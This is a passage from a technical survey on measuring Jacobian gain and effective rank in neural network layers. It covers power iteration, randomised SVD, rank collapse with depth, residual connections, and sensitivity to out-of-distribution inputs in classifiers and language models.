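Papers often use "effective rank" for quite different calculations. Chung and Kim define the effective rank of a Jacobian as the participation ratio of its raw singular values σ. They describe this as the same formula they apply to the covariance of an encoder's outputs, but covariance eigenvalues are already the squared singular values of the centred data, up to a constant, so the equivalent for a Jacobian would use σ². On the running example, the raw version gives 1.64 and the squared version gives 1.06. Effective ranks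 from different papers are comparable only if they apply the same formula to the same kind of matrix.

### Subtracting the identity

Rank formulas give misleading results when applied to the full Jacobian of a layer with a residual update. For example, suppose a layer in 4,096 dimensions passes its input through and adds 0.1 times the input's component along one direction. Its Jacobian has one singular value of 1.1 and 4,095 of 1, so its stable rank is (4,095 + 1.21)/1.21 ≈ 3,385. The update, which is the only change the layer makes to its input, has a stable rank of 1.

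The figure of 3,385 mostly reflects the identity matrix. It also changes with the sign and size of the update, even though the update's rank stays at 1. If the layer subtracted 0.1 times the component instead of adding it, the stable rank would be about 4,096. If it added 9 times the component, the stable rank would fall to about 42.

For this reason Sharma and colleagues compute the singular values of W − I, where W is their fitted surrogate, and use them to measure how far the layer departs from the identity map. They report stable rank for W − I but norm gain for the whole layer, so a reader can't combine the two figures using the relation between average gain, worst-case gain and stable rank. They also define norm gain using the layer's real outputs but plot it using the surrogate's predictions, and the two agree only where the fit is good.

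The gain of a residual layer must include both the skip connection and the update, because the update can reinforce or cancel the input change that the skip connection carries forward. A full description of the layer therefore includes the gain of I + K and the effective rank of K, where K is the Jacobian of the update.

The Jacobians of some layers have no identity term to subtract. Many image networks change the number of channels between stages, and the shortcut connection there multiplies the input by a matrix. Some transformers normalise after adding the update, which also rescales the input carried by the shortcut. In these cases, researchers should subtract the Jacobian of the shortcut path or report that they subtracted nothing.

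### Working without the full matrix

Computing a full Jacobian can take an impractical amount of memory and time. Feng and colleagues report that computing the full Jacobians from the input to the inner layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, took over 150 gigabytes of GPU memory and several days for a single image. Most of the quantities above need only products of J with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing J.

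A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, comes from carrying a perturbation v forward through the calculation alongside x and applying the chain rule at each operation. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀw, starts from a vector w at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, which requires keeping the intermediate values in memory. Each product takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the layer once. For a residual update, the products are Kv = Jv − v and Kᵀw = Jᵀw − w. A quick test of the code is to draw random v and w and check that wᵀ(Jv) equals (Jᵀw)ᵀv up to rounding error.

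| Quantity, for a layer of width 4,096 | Method | Products needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All singular values | Build J one column or row at a time | 4,096 | Memory |
| Worst-case gain | Power iteration | 2 per step | Stopping early gives too low a value |
| Average gain | Random probes | 1 per probe | Noise when few directions dominate |
| Participation ratio, squared values | Random probes through J and then Jᵀ | 2 per probe | More noise of the same kind |
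| Largest k singular values | Randomised singular value decomposition with p spare probes and q power iterations | 2(q + 1)(k + p) | Missing the small values |

A fitted surrogate is already an explicit matrix, so it doesn't need these shortcuts. An ordinary singular value decomposition of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix usually takes less than a minute.

### Power iteration for the worst-case gain

Power iteration starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeats three operations:

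1. Compute u = Jv and record its length as the current estimate of σ₁.
2. Compute Jᵀu.
3. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.

Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th principal direction by σᵢ², so the leading component gradually dominates. For diag(10, 1, 1, 1), starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the estimates are 5.07, 9.9985 and then 10 to six decimal places. They converge this fast because the other components shrink a hundredfold per round relative to the leading one.

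The estimate converges much more slowly for the residual layer with one singular value of 1.1 and 4,095 of 1. The other directions shrink relative to the leading one by a factor of only 1.21 per round, and a random start in 4,096 dimensions has hardly any component along the leading direction. For a typical start, the estimate is 1.0002 after five rounds, 1.001 after ten, 1.03 after twenty and 1.096 after thirty. Someone who stops when successive estimates agree to three decimal places would stop almost immediately and wrongly conclude that the layer amplifies nothing.

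Since ‖Jv‖ can't exceed σ₁ when v has length 1, stopping power iteration early always gives too low a value. An estimate above the true σ₁, like the one Islam and colleagues got from finite differences, points to rounding error. Stopping early also inflates the stable rank, which has σ₁² in its denominator. Running from several random starts helps expose the problem, though in this example every start would stall near 1. A better check is to run power iteration on the update first, where it converges in one round, and then use the direction it finds as the start for the whole layer, which gives 1.1 at once in this example.

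### Random probes for the average gain

If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² is ‖J‖_F². Averaging ‖Jv‖² over M such probes and dividing by n estimates the square of the average gain. With Gaussian probes, the relative standard error of the estimate of ‖J‖_F² is √(2/(M·PR)), where PR is the participation ratio of the squared singular values. With 50 probes, the error is about 0.6% if PR is 1,000, but 20% if a single direction dominates. The method is therefore least accurate for low-rank amplifiers, which are often the layers of most interest.

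Jelenić and colleagues use a variant to detect OOD text by scoring how smoothly a classifier transforms an input from one layer to the next. They draw pairs of random vectors, v and w, and average (wᵀJv)², which also has mean ‖J‖_F². This uses only the projection of Jv onto w, even though the whole vector has already been computed. Its relative error is √((2 + 6/PR)/M). For their 50 pairs that is about 20% when PR is large and 40% when one direction dominates, so using ‖Jv‖² would have given less noise for the same number of products. The error matters more when classifying a single text than when comparing averages over thousands.

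They chose the Frobenius norm over the worst-case gain because it takes less computation, and argued that all matrix norms are equivalent. Equivalence here means only that the two norms stay within a constant factor of each other. In 4,096 dimensions that factor is 64, which is large enough that the order of two inputs can depend on which norm is used.

Random probes can also estimate the participation ratio on squared values, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴. The average of ‖Jv‖² estimates Σσ². The denominator is the squared Frobenius norm of JᵀJ, so the average of ‖JᵀJv‖² over the same probes estimates it, with one more product per probe. This doesn't work for the raw-value version, because Σσ isn't the squared Frobenius norm of any product of J and Jᵀ. Computing that version or the entropy rank requires the singular values.

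### Randomised singular value decomposition

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding Structure with Randomness*, describe a way to find the largest k singular values together. The idea is that a random vector sent through a matrix mostly comes out along the matrix's strong directions, so a few such outputs span nearly everything that matters:

1. Draw k + p random input vectors.
2. Send each through J, which takes k + p Jacobian-vector products.
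3. Replace the outputs with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, and let these be the columns of Q.
4. Compute the small matrix B = QᵀJ, which takes k + p vector-Jacobian products.
5. Take the ordinary singular value decomposition of B. Its singular values approximate the largest ones of J.

The method uses p spare vectors because the weaker directions of J shift each output slightly out of the subspace spanned by the strongest ones. Halko and colleagues found that p = 5 or 10 often gives excellent results, and that the probability of failure falls faster than exponentially as p grows. Older methods such as Lanczos iteration can be more accurate for the same number of operations, but they are numerically unstable and must compute their products one after another. The random method can compute its products in parallel, which suits a GPU.

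When the singular values fall off slowly, the outputs in step 2 contain large components along the weaker directions. Multiplying the outputs by Jᵀ and then J another q times shrinks these components relative to the leading ones, as in power iteration. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) warns that doing this naively is unstable when the singular values span a wide range, and recommends making the vectors orthogonal again in each round. Without that step, a direction whose singular value is 5% of the largest is scaled down to 0.05⁷, or about 10⁻⁹, of the leading one after three rounds. This is below the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so the direction is lost to rounding.

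The number of probes also limits the effective rank that can be measured. Chung and Kim used 32 probe directions and five power iterations on 100 images per encoder, so their effective rank cannot exceed 32. Randomly initialised versions of their encoders averaged about 31, so the untrained networks spread their sensitivity over at least about 30 directions, and possibly hundreds. Repeating the measurement with five sets of noise images changed the results by about 2% or less, but this does not rule out an underestimate, because the limit of 32 applies to every repeat.

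The discarded small values matter most for measures that use raw singular values. If one singular value is 10 and the other 4,095 are 0.1, the small values sum to 409.5.

| Measure | All 4,096 values | Largest 32 only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.41 | 1.003 |
| Participation ratio, squared values | 1.99 | 1.006 |
| Participation ratio, raw values | 1,249 | 1.71 |

Both columns are correct but measure different things. The raw-value measure is below 2 when calculated from only the largest 32 singular values and above 1,000 when calculated from all of them. Random probes can check how much the largest 32 leave out, using little compute, by estimating Σσ² over all the values. Here that total is about 141, of which the largest 32 account for only 100.

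Chung and Kim's calculation took five to ten minutes per encoder on one GPU. With the recipe above, 32 probes and five power iterations need 384 products per image. Most of their encoders have only 384 to 2,048 outputs, and each backward product gives the Jacobian's row for one output. An encoder with 768 outputs would therefore need 768 backward products and about half a gigabyte of memory per image to give every singular value. The exact spectrum may be worth the extra computation and memory for encoders this narrow, although Chung and Kim call building the full Jacobian intractable for their inputs of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours).

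### Counting directions above a cutoff

Counting the singular values above a threshold ε gives a number with a clear meaning, which the smoother formulas lack. Halko and colleagues note that this count is the smallest rank at which a matrix can approximate J with a worst-case error of at most ε. Choosing ε is difficult, and researchers use three different conventions.

In *Learning to Compress*, Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) define robust local rank as the number of singular values above an absolute cutoff ε in the Jacobian from the network's input to a given layer (before its activation function), averaged over the data. They trained two small fully connected networks, one on synthetic data and one on handwritten digits, and found that this rank dropped in every layer late in training. They interpret the drop as the network compressing its inputs into fewer dimensions. However, the count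 depends on scale. For example, multiplying the singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) by 0.1 lowers the number above 0.5 from 4 to 1, although the relative strength of the directions hasn't changed. A falling local rank can therefore mean fewer directions or weaker gain overall, and plotting σ₁ beside it would separate the two.

Feng and colleagues set the cutoff at a fixed fraction of σ₁, so rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the count, but increasing σ₁ alone can lower it. With a cutoff at 5% of the largest value, singular values of (10, 1, 1, 1) give a count of 4 and (30, 1, 1, 1) give a count of 1. The layer has become more sensitive along one direction and no less sensitive along the others, yet its rank appears to have collapsed. They prove that sufficiently small noise leaves the count unchanged unless the cutoff equals a singular value. In practice, a cutoff close to a cluster of singular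 values is nearly as bad. Repeating the count at cutoffs several times larger and smaller shows whether a result depends on the cutoff.

Huang, Huang and Meng (2024), in *Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think*, measure a layer's rank as the smallest number of squared singular values that add up to 95% of their sum, where the singular values are those of the Jacobian of the layer's output with respect to the network's input. To estimate the rank, they multiply the layer's output by random vectors, compute the gradient of each result with respect to the network's input, and collect the gradients as the columns of a matrix U. They then use the eigenvalues of UᵀU in place of the squared singular values. The number of random vectors is 10% of the layer's width, so the estimate for a layer of width 4,096 can't exceed about 410.

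They also add the gradients over all the images in a batch before computing the eigenvalues, which gives the rank of the summed Jacobian. This can be higher or lower than the rank at a typical input. For example, the Jacobians diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) each have rank 2 but their sum has rank 1, while diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have rank 1 but their sum has rank 2. Patel and Shwartz Ziv avoid this by computing the rank at each input and then averaging, as do Chung and Kim.

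Huang and colleagues wanted to predict privacy leaks, meaning how easily an attacker who sees a layer's activations can tell whether an image was in the training set. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the rank fell early in training and later recovered. By the end it was about 16 times its minimum in the last convolutional layer, where the attack was right 72.9% of the time, and almost exactly at its minimum in the first, where the attack was right 54.8% of the time. In the layers between, rank recovery and attack accuracy also rose together, but both rose with depth, so the rank may not predict leaks any better than a layer's position does. The pattern did not hold across networks. A one-layer network for handwritten digits had the highest attack accuracy of all, 78.3%, although its rank recovered by less than 1%.

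Feng and colleagues also found an estimate for deep networks that needs less computation, the partial rank, which uses only the columns of the Jacobian that belong to a small patch of the input image. The partial rank is a lower bound on the full rank, and they prove that the change in partial rank from one layer to the next is a lower bound on the change in full rank. The proof concerns exact rank, but their measurements count the singular values above a fraction of σ₁, and this count can increase as layers are added, while exact rank cannot. For example, if the first layer's Jacobian is diag(10, 0.5) and the second's is diag(0.1, 1), a cutoff at 10% of the largest value gives a count of 1 for the first layer, but the two layers together have the Jacobian diag(1, 0.5) and a count of 2.

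## Following gain through many layers

A perturbation to a network's input passes through every layer in turn, and each layer acts on whatever the earlier layers have made of it. The chain rule turns this into a matrix product. Let J₁ be the Jacobian of layer 1 at the given input, J₂ the Jacobian of layer 2 at the activation that layer 1 produces, and so on up to layer L. The Jacobian of the whole network is then

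J = J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁.

Like its factors, the product holds only for very small changes at that one input.

### Why layer gains don't simply multiply

For two layers and a perturbation v of length 1,

‖J₂J₁v‖ ≤ σ₁(J₂) ‖J₁v‖ ≤ σ₁(J₂) σ₁(J₁),

where σ₁ is the worst-case gain. The two ends are equal only if v lies along the direction that J₁ stretches most and comes out along the direction that J₂ stretches most. The same holds for longer chains. The product of the layers' worst-case gains is therefore an upper limit, which the network reaches only if the directions line up at every step.

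Suppose 32 layers each have a worst-case gain of 1.08, which would look harmless in a single layer. If each layer maps the direction it enlarges most onto the direction the next layer enlarges most, the network's worst-case gain is 1.08³², or about 11.7. If each layer instead enlarges a different one of 32 perpendicular directions and leaves the rest unchanged, the network's worst-case gain is only 1.08. Separate measurements of each layer's gain would be the same for both networks.

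Strong layers can also cancel. Suppose two layers both have the Jacobian diag(10, 0.1), so each stretches the first axis by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth. The limit on their combined gain is 100. Now put a rotation by a quarter turn between them. A perturbation along the first axis grows tenfold, turns onto the second axis, and shrinks tenfold. A perturbation along the second axis shrinks first and then grows. The combined matrix is a pure rotation, with a gain of exactly 1. The cancellation depends on the angle:

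| Turn between the layers | Combined worst-case gain |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100 |
| 45° | 70.7 |
| 80° | 17.4 |
| 89° | 2.2 |
| 90° | 1 |

In two dimensions, only a rotation very close to 90 degrees removes most of the gain, but in high dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so they are within about a degree of perpendicular. Layers with unrelated weights will therefore rarely amplify the same direction, and large compounded gains require some process, such as training, to align the layers.

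### A limit for residual layers, and a test of it

If a layer's residual update has worst-case gain ρ, the whole layer's worst-case gain is at most 1 + ρ. When ρ is below 1, every perturbation also keeps at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its length through the layer. In a 32-layer network with ρ = 0.08 in every layer, a small perturbation's final length is between 0.07 and 11.7 times its original length.

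Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, uses the factor 1 + ρ to limit the effect of rounding errors, which enter at every layer and not only at the input. To first order, the error in the final activation X_L, relative to its length, is at most

u Σ_ℓ (M_ℓ / ‖X_L‖) (1 + ρ_{ℓ+1}) ⋯ (1 + ρ_L),

where u is the precision of the arithmetic and M_ℓ measures how much error layer ℓ makes of its own. An error made early passes through more factors. With ρ = 0.08 throughout, the limit multiplies an error from layer 1 by about 10.9 and leaves an error from layer 32 as it is.

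Baek turned the formula into a risk score and tested it on GPT-2. The score correlated positively with the measured difference between low-precision and 32-bit results in all 18 runs, and it did better than a version without the (1 + ρ) factors in 17 of them. It was weaker at ranking the layers by how much error they contributed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.362. The test supports the idea that later layers carry errors forward, but it doesn't show how close the limit is to the true error, because the score replaces the formula's exact terms with estimates that are practical to compute during a run. The test also covered only rounding at a fixed input, so it doesn't show whether unfamiliar inputs have larger values of ρ.

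### Why long products lose rank

Multiplying diag(10, 0.1) by itself k times gives singular values of 10ᵏ and 0.1ᵏ. The ratio between them grows a hundredfold with each layer, and the stable rank is soon almost exactly 1. Random rotations between the layers slow this growth but don't generally stop it.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that the exact rank of the Jacobian from the input to layer k never rises as k increases, as long as the layers are smooth almost everywhere. This follows from the chain rule, because the rank of a product of matrices can't exceed the rank of any factor. The rank can fall at layers whose output is unaffected by some change in their input, such as a change in length for a normalisation layer.

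This theorem allows the rank to stay constant, so they added one about how quickly the singular values separate. If every layer's Jacobian is an independent n × n matrix of standard Gaussian numbers, the k-th singular value of the product shrinks relative to the largest, in the limit of many layers, by a factor per layer of

exp(½[ψ((n − k + 1)/2) − ψ(n/2)]),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For n = 2 and k = 2 the factor is exactly ½. For n = 1,000 it is about 0.71 for the 500th singular value but 0.9995 for the second. At these rates, 50 layers would reduce the 500th singular value to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the largest and the second to about 97.5%. The theorem says that the rank eventually collapses to 1, but in a layer of this width that would take thousands of layers. Losing half the directions takes a few dozen.

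Feng and colleagues found that the rank fell exponentially with depth in a toy network of 50 dense layers with 1,000 units each. It also fell with depth in six trained image classifiers, including residual networks and transformers, where they measured the partial rank for a central patch of the image. Trained layers are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the similarity between the curves suggests but doesn't confirm the theorem's mechanism. Their cutoff was also very low. With 768 singular values, a direction counts as lost only when its singular value falls below about 0.00009 times the largest.

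Researchers have suggested that low rank could cause trouble under distribution shift. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, 131 of the 2,048 directions in the final layer were enough to keep 95% of the accuracy. The categories have to share those directions, and the score for "hamster" was close to a fixed weighted sum of a few other scores, with "broccoli" weighted most heavily. That sum recognised 98% of the hamster photographs, against 100% for the original score. A network that relies on such coincidences might well fail on new kinds of images, but the test used ImageNet's own validation set and so did not check this.

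### How residual connections and wide blocks preserve rank

Expanding the product for two residual layers shows why the identity matters:

(I + K₂)(I + K₁) = I + K₁ + K₂ + K₂K₁.

Each term is a path through the network. The identity term follows only the skip connections and has full rank. The last term goes through both updates, so it loses rank as any product does. With L layers there are 2ᴸ paths, and the rank of their sum depends on how much the long paths contribute.

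Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, worked out this balance for stacks of feed-forward blocks with random, untrained weights. The controlling quantity is the Frobenius norm of the update's Jacobian divided by that of the identity, which is the update's average gain, r. The updates of different layers are nearly independent at this stage, so their paths add up like the steps of a random walk. There are about Lᵏ/k! paths through k updates, each of relative size about rᵏ, and together they have a size of about

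(r√L)ᵏ / √k!.

Rank should therefore start to fall when r√L reaches about 1, which happens at around 100 layers for r = 0.1. Everett tested the square-root rule by finding how much the updates had to weaken with depth to keep the rank constant. The fitted exponents were between −0.46 and −0.57, and the theoretical value is −0.5. Everett measured rank as the entropy rank of the raw singular values, divided by the width.

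In a network 256 units wide and 48 blocks deep, the rank collapsed without skip connections. With one skip around every fourth block, the rank fell from block to block and recovered at each skip.

Whether r stays constant depends on where the normalisation layer is placed. The original transformer normalised the activation after adding the update (Post-Norm), which resets the activation's length at every block. Most current language models normalise only the input to each update (Pre-Norm), so the activation grows longer with depth. RMSNorm's Jacobian is inversely proportional to that length, so in an untrained Pre-Norm network r falls roughly as 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number. Everett found that the rank levelled off under Pre-Norm and fell towards zero under Post-Norm.

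Everett tested whether the rank collapses because each Post-Norm layer removes one direction, the one along the activation. The test used the same detached divisor as Golden, which keeps the rescaling but removes no direction. The rank still collapsed, and the ranks with and without the detached divisor never differed by more than 0.4% of the width.

Loss of rank coincided with failure to train. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every Pre-Norm network in the grid started with a rank above 20% of the width and trained successfully. Post-Norm networks that started at 1–2% fell to an accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. The grid varied depth and weight scale, which also affect gradient size, so this doesn't isolate rank as the cause. Everett calls the experiment a coarse test because CIFAR-10 is easy even for shallow networks.

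High rank isn't always better. The deep layers of a Pre-Norm network preserve rank partly because they change their input little, and a network made entirely of skip connections would preserve rank perfectly but return its input unchanged.

Width helps in a different way, by preserving rank inside the update. A feed-forward block uses one matrix to expand its input from d to m entries, applies the activation function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to d entries. A ReLU switches off about half of the m units for a random input, so the rest can span all d input directions only if m is at least 2d. At exactly 2d, the smallest singular value of the surviving part of the first matrix is close to zero. Random matrix theory predicts that the largest singular value is about 5.8 times the smallest at 4d, the usual choice, and 3 times at 8d. For the smooth functions GELU and SiLU, the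 minimum widths are about 2.2d and 2.6d. Everett leaves open the case of gated blocks, which many current models use.

All of this describes untrained networks, in which the updates are unrelated. Everett also compared the feed-forward Jacobians of two sizes of GPT-2 before and after training, on a fixed prompt. Before training, the Jacobians of different blocks had almost no correlation. After training, their average correlation was 0.18 in the small model and 0.15 in the medium one, and their sum was 1.78 and 2.23 times as large as it would be for unrelated blocks. Complete agreement would have given 3.26 and 4.59. Training therefore makes the updates reinforce each other, and their sum reaches about half the size that complete agreement would give. The comparison measures whether updates add up along the skip connection, not whether one block's output falls into the direction that the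 next block amplifies.

### How perturbations grow in trained language models

Jaca and colleagues followed perturbations through all 28 layers of a language model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, and also measured the gain of each component separately. The feed-forward block had a worst-case gain above 1 in every layer, and its average gain was above 1 in all but the first few. Both gains tended to rise towards the end of the network. Attention, treated as a function of the whole sequence, also had a worst-case gain above 1 in every layer, and this gain grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

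When a single token's vector was perturbed, the disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle ones, and shrank in the last ones. If the gains described above compounded, it should have grown fastest in the last layers. The paper's conclusion describes the pattern as expansion through the middle of the network, but its reported results show that the growth came before the middle layers. The pattern was qualitatively the same in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

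The component gains can fail to match the disturbance for two reasons. The feed-forward gains leave out the normalisation in front of each block, which divides a perturbation by the activation's root-mean-square size. The update can also cancel part of the perturbation carried by the skip connection, which is the only way a small perturbation can shrink across a residual layer. Jaca and colleagues interpret the plateau as the model mixing information from the context and the late contraction as the model settling on its next word. The disturbance sizes are consistent with this interpretation but don't test it.

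Because the response in the middle layers is nearly linear, the product of Jacobians should describe it well for perturbations of the sizes they tested. The final output is less regular, because the model has to choose a token. In a separate experiment, they perturbed a whole prompt slightly and let the model generate text, always taking its most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the perturbed and unperturbed runs at first produced identical tokens, while the difference between their activations stayed small or shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the runs diverged quickly.

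Attention carries the perturbation from one token to the next, and the outcome depended on how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost immediately. With intermediate windows, they again did not separate, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed.

### Finding where the growth happens

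The same kind of experiment can show which layers enlarge a perturbation in any network:

1. Run the network on an input and save the activation h_ℓ after every layer, for every token if it is a transformer.
2. Choose a starting layer and a direction, and add a perturbation along that direction. Its size should be a fixed small fraction of the activation's length, inside the linear range and above the rounding floor.
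3. Run the rest of the network, save the new activations, and subtract the old ones to get the difference δ_ℓ after each layer.
4. Record the absolute size ‖δ_ℓ‖ and the relative size ‖δ_ℓ‖/‖h_ℓ‖, each divided by its value at the start.
5. Repeat with many random directions, with natural differences such as those between paraphrases, and with the worst direction for the whole stretch of layers, which power iteration on the product can find.
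6. Repeat over many inputs, and report the median and the spread. A few extreme inputs can dominate a mean.

A jump in a perturbation's size at one layer can depend on how earlier layers have turned the perturbation. In the quarter-turn example, a perturbation of length 0.01 along the first axis grows to 0.1 after the first layer and shrinks back to 0.01 after the second, so the second layer appears to contract. A perturbation of the same length along the second axis shrinks to 0.001 and then returns to 0.01, so the same layer appears to amplify. Adding a fresh random perturbation just before the suspected layer tests for this. If the layer amplifies the incoming perturbation much more than the fresh one, the earlier layers have turned the incoming one into a direction that this layer enlarges.

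### How re-normalisation can mislead

Dividing a perturbation's size by the activation's length can make the perturbation seem to shrink when it hasn't changed. In Everett's untrained Pre-Norm networks, the activation's root-mean-square size grew from 1 to about 14.5 over 384 blocks, so a perturbation that the skip connections carried through unchanged would end up with 7% of its original relative size. In the trained GPT-2 models, the activation grew mostly in the final blocks, so the relative size could dip there even if no layer damped the perturbation. Absolute size can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can keep growing while the next update, whose input is normalised, receives a smaller and smaller change. Plotting both curves shows whether the perturbation or the activation changed.

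This matters most when comparing familiar and shifted inputs. If the shifted inputs have longer activation vectors, the same absolute disturbance will be smaller relative to the vector's length, even if the layers respond in the same way.

Measuring after a normalisation layer causes another error, because the layer removes any part of the perturbation that points along the activation. Jaca and colleagues point out that the skip connection still carries that part forward, and a later layer may turn it into a direction that normalisation doesn't remove. Some software applies the model's final normalisation to the last layer's activations but not to those of earlier layers, which can produce a sudden change at the end of the curve.

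Some procedures instead rescale the perturbation to its starting length after every layer and multiply the recorded growth factors. For small perturbations, this gives the right total as long as each step keeps the perturbation's direction from the previous layer. Drawing a new random direction at every layer loses the alignment between layers. For the two layers with a quarter turn between them, the estimated gain would be about 7.07 × 7.07 = 50, when the true gain is 1. For 32 aligned layers in 4,096 dimensions that each enlarge a single direction by a factor of 1.08, the estimate would be about 1.001, when the network can enlarge that direction by a factor of 11.7.

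## Whether unfamiliar inputs are amplified more: classifiers and vision encoders

In some experiments on classifiers and vision encoders, a small change had a larger effect when the input was unfamiliar. In others, unfamiliar inputs produced activations with smaller norms, which might suggest damping. Both findings can be true of the same layer, because sensitivity to small changes and activation size are different quantities. The results also vary with the layer, the architecture and the kind of shift.

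### Sensitivity near the training images and away from them

Novak and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network, with 20 layers of 200 units, on the MNIST handwritten digits and averaged the results over 128 training runs. They measured the network's sensitivity as they moved the input around ellipses in the space of possible images. Some ellipses passed through three training images of different digits, so the points in between were blends of those images. Others passed through three images of the same digit. For comparison, they drew random ellipses, which almost certainly came nowhere near a real image, although their points had about the same expected length as the training images.

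At each point they calculated the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the pixels to the class probabilities. They also counted how many units switched on or off between neighbouring points, which shows how often the input entered a new linear region. Both measures dropped sharply near each of the three training images and rose between them. The rise was smaller between images of the same digit, whose blends look more like real digits. There was no such drop along the random ellipses.

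A separate experiment suggests that training produces this pattern. Novak and colleagues took a flat slice of input space through three training images and mapped the borders at which units in the last hidden layer switch, before and after training. After training, the three images lay in areas with relatively few borders.

The ellipse experiment used only one architecture and one simple dataset. The same study also covers thousands of fully connected networks with different widths, depths and optimisers. On all four image datasets, networks that were less sensitive around test images also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Those test images were in-distribution, so this result gives little evidence about distribution shift.

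### How the softmax affects the measurement

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Novak and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the probabilities, which combines the sensitivity of the scores with that of the softmax. With two classes, a small change in the difference between the scores changes the probability p of one class by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.24 when p is 0.6. A network that is 99% confident near its training images and 60% confident elsewhere would therefore appear about 24 times as sensitive elsewhere, even if its scores were equally sensitive in both places.

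Novak and colleagues derived a similar result for n classes, assuming that the sensitivity of the scores varies little between classes and between inputs. The Jacobian of the correct class's probability then has a length between about

√(n/(n − 1)) √M p(1 − p) and √2 √M p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the correct class and M is the average squared length of a class score's gradient. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 both when p is 0.999 and when p is 0.001. This helps explain why some misclassified test images had a far lower Jacobian norm than correctly classified ones: the network was confident and wrong. It also suggests that the measure works partly by detecting low confidence. The Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well.

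The drop in the Jacobian norm near training images may therefore partly reflect high confidence there. The count of switching units, which doesn't involve the softmax, showed the same pattern, so the hidden layers also behave differently near the data. However, this count measures how often the Jacobian changes, not how large it is. The experiment gives good evidence that class probabilities are more sensitive away from the training digits, and weaker evidence that individual layers have a higher gain there.

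### Measuring one layer at a time in text classifiers

Jelenić and colleagues measured the gain of individual layers, excluding the final softmax. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text classification tasks. Both models have 12 layers and use 768-dimensional vectors. Their method, BLOOD, uses random probes to estimate the squared Frobenius norm of a layer's Jacobian for a given text, and classifies the text as OOD if the estimate is high.

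The Jacobian covers only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, which the classifier uses for its prediction. The score therefore misses any effect a perturbation has through the other tokens.

The OOD texts came from a large and varied corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark. The researchers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID text. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. They scored each text in two ways, by averaging over the layers and by using the last layer alone:

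| Task used for training | RoBERTa, average | RoBERTa, last layer | ELECTRA, average | ELECTRA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 50.6 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| Subjective or objective text | 52.0 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| News topics | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| Types of question | 69.6 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Patent categories | 87.2 | 89.5 | 86.1 | 96.7 |
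| Product categories of reviews | 91.4 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| Film genres | 88.2 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup topics | 83.5 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

The last layer had a higher gain on OOD texts in all 16 comparisons, although the gains for ID and OOD texts overlapped heavily in some. RoBERTa's average gain across layers hardly differed between ID and OOD texts on the first two tasks. Jelenić and colleagues attribute the last layer's advantage to fine-tuning, which changed the upper layers' activations more than the lower ones'. In both models, the difference in gain was larger in the layers that fine-tuning had changed more.

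The BLOOD score often did better than other methods that need only the trained model, such as checking how confident the classifier is. However, a method that measures how far a text's activations lie from those of the training classes did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though it needs the training data and BLOOD doesn't. This distance was therefore usually a better sign of unfamiliarity than the gain.

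### Whether training lowers the gain on familiar texts or raises it on others

Fine-tuning could produce a higher gain on OOD texts than on ID texts in two ways. Suppose a layer has a gain of 3 on all texts before fine-tuning. Training could lower the gain to 1 on ID texts and leave it at 3 on OOD texts, or leave it at 3 on ID texts and raise it to 9 on OOD texts. The ratio of OOD to ID gain would be 3 in both cases, but training would have made the layer more sensitive only in the second.

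Jelenić and colleagues found signs of both effects. They measured how far fine-tuning moved each text's activations, averaged over the layers, in random pairs of one ID and one OOD text. In ELECTRA, the ID text moved farther in 77% to nearly 100% of pairs, depending on the task. This fits the idea that training smooths the layers around familiar texts and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. In RoBERTa, the figure was only 34% to 56% on the four tasks with the most categories. They suggest that these harder tasks required larger changes, which also made the layers more sensitive around OOD texts. Their measurements on product reviews show that RoBERTa's layers did become more sensitive after fine-tuning.

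They tested this explanation by reducing three of the tasks to two categories each. If easier tasks don't change the response to OOD texts, the gain should separate OOD from in-distribution texts less well. For patents, the last layer's AUROC fell from 96.7 to 71.7 in ELECTRA and from 89.5 to 79.7 in RoBERTa. But ELECTRA's AUROC fell by only one point for product reviews and rose by almost one for film genres. Its AUROC for the simplified patents also had a standard deviation of 16.4 points over five training runs. The explanation therefore fits only some of the results.

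### Smaller shifts and other architectures

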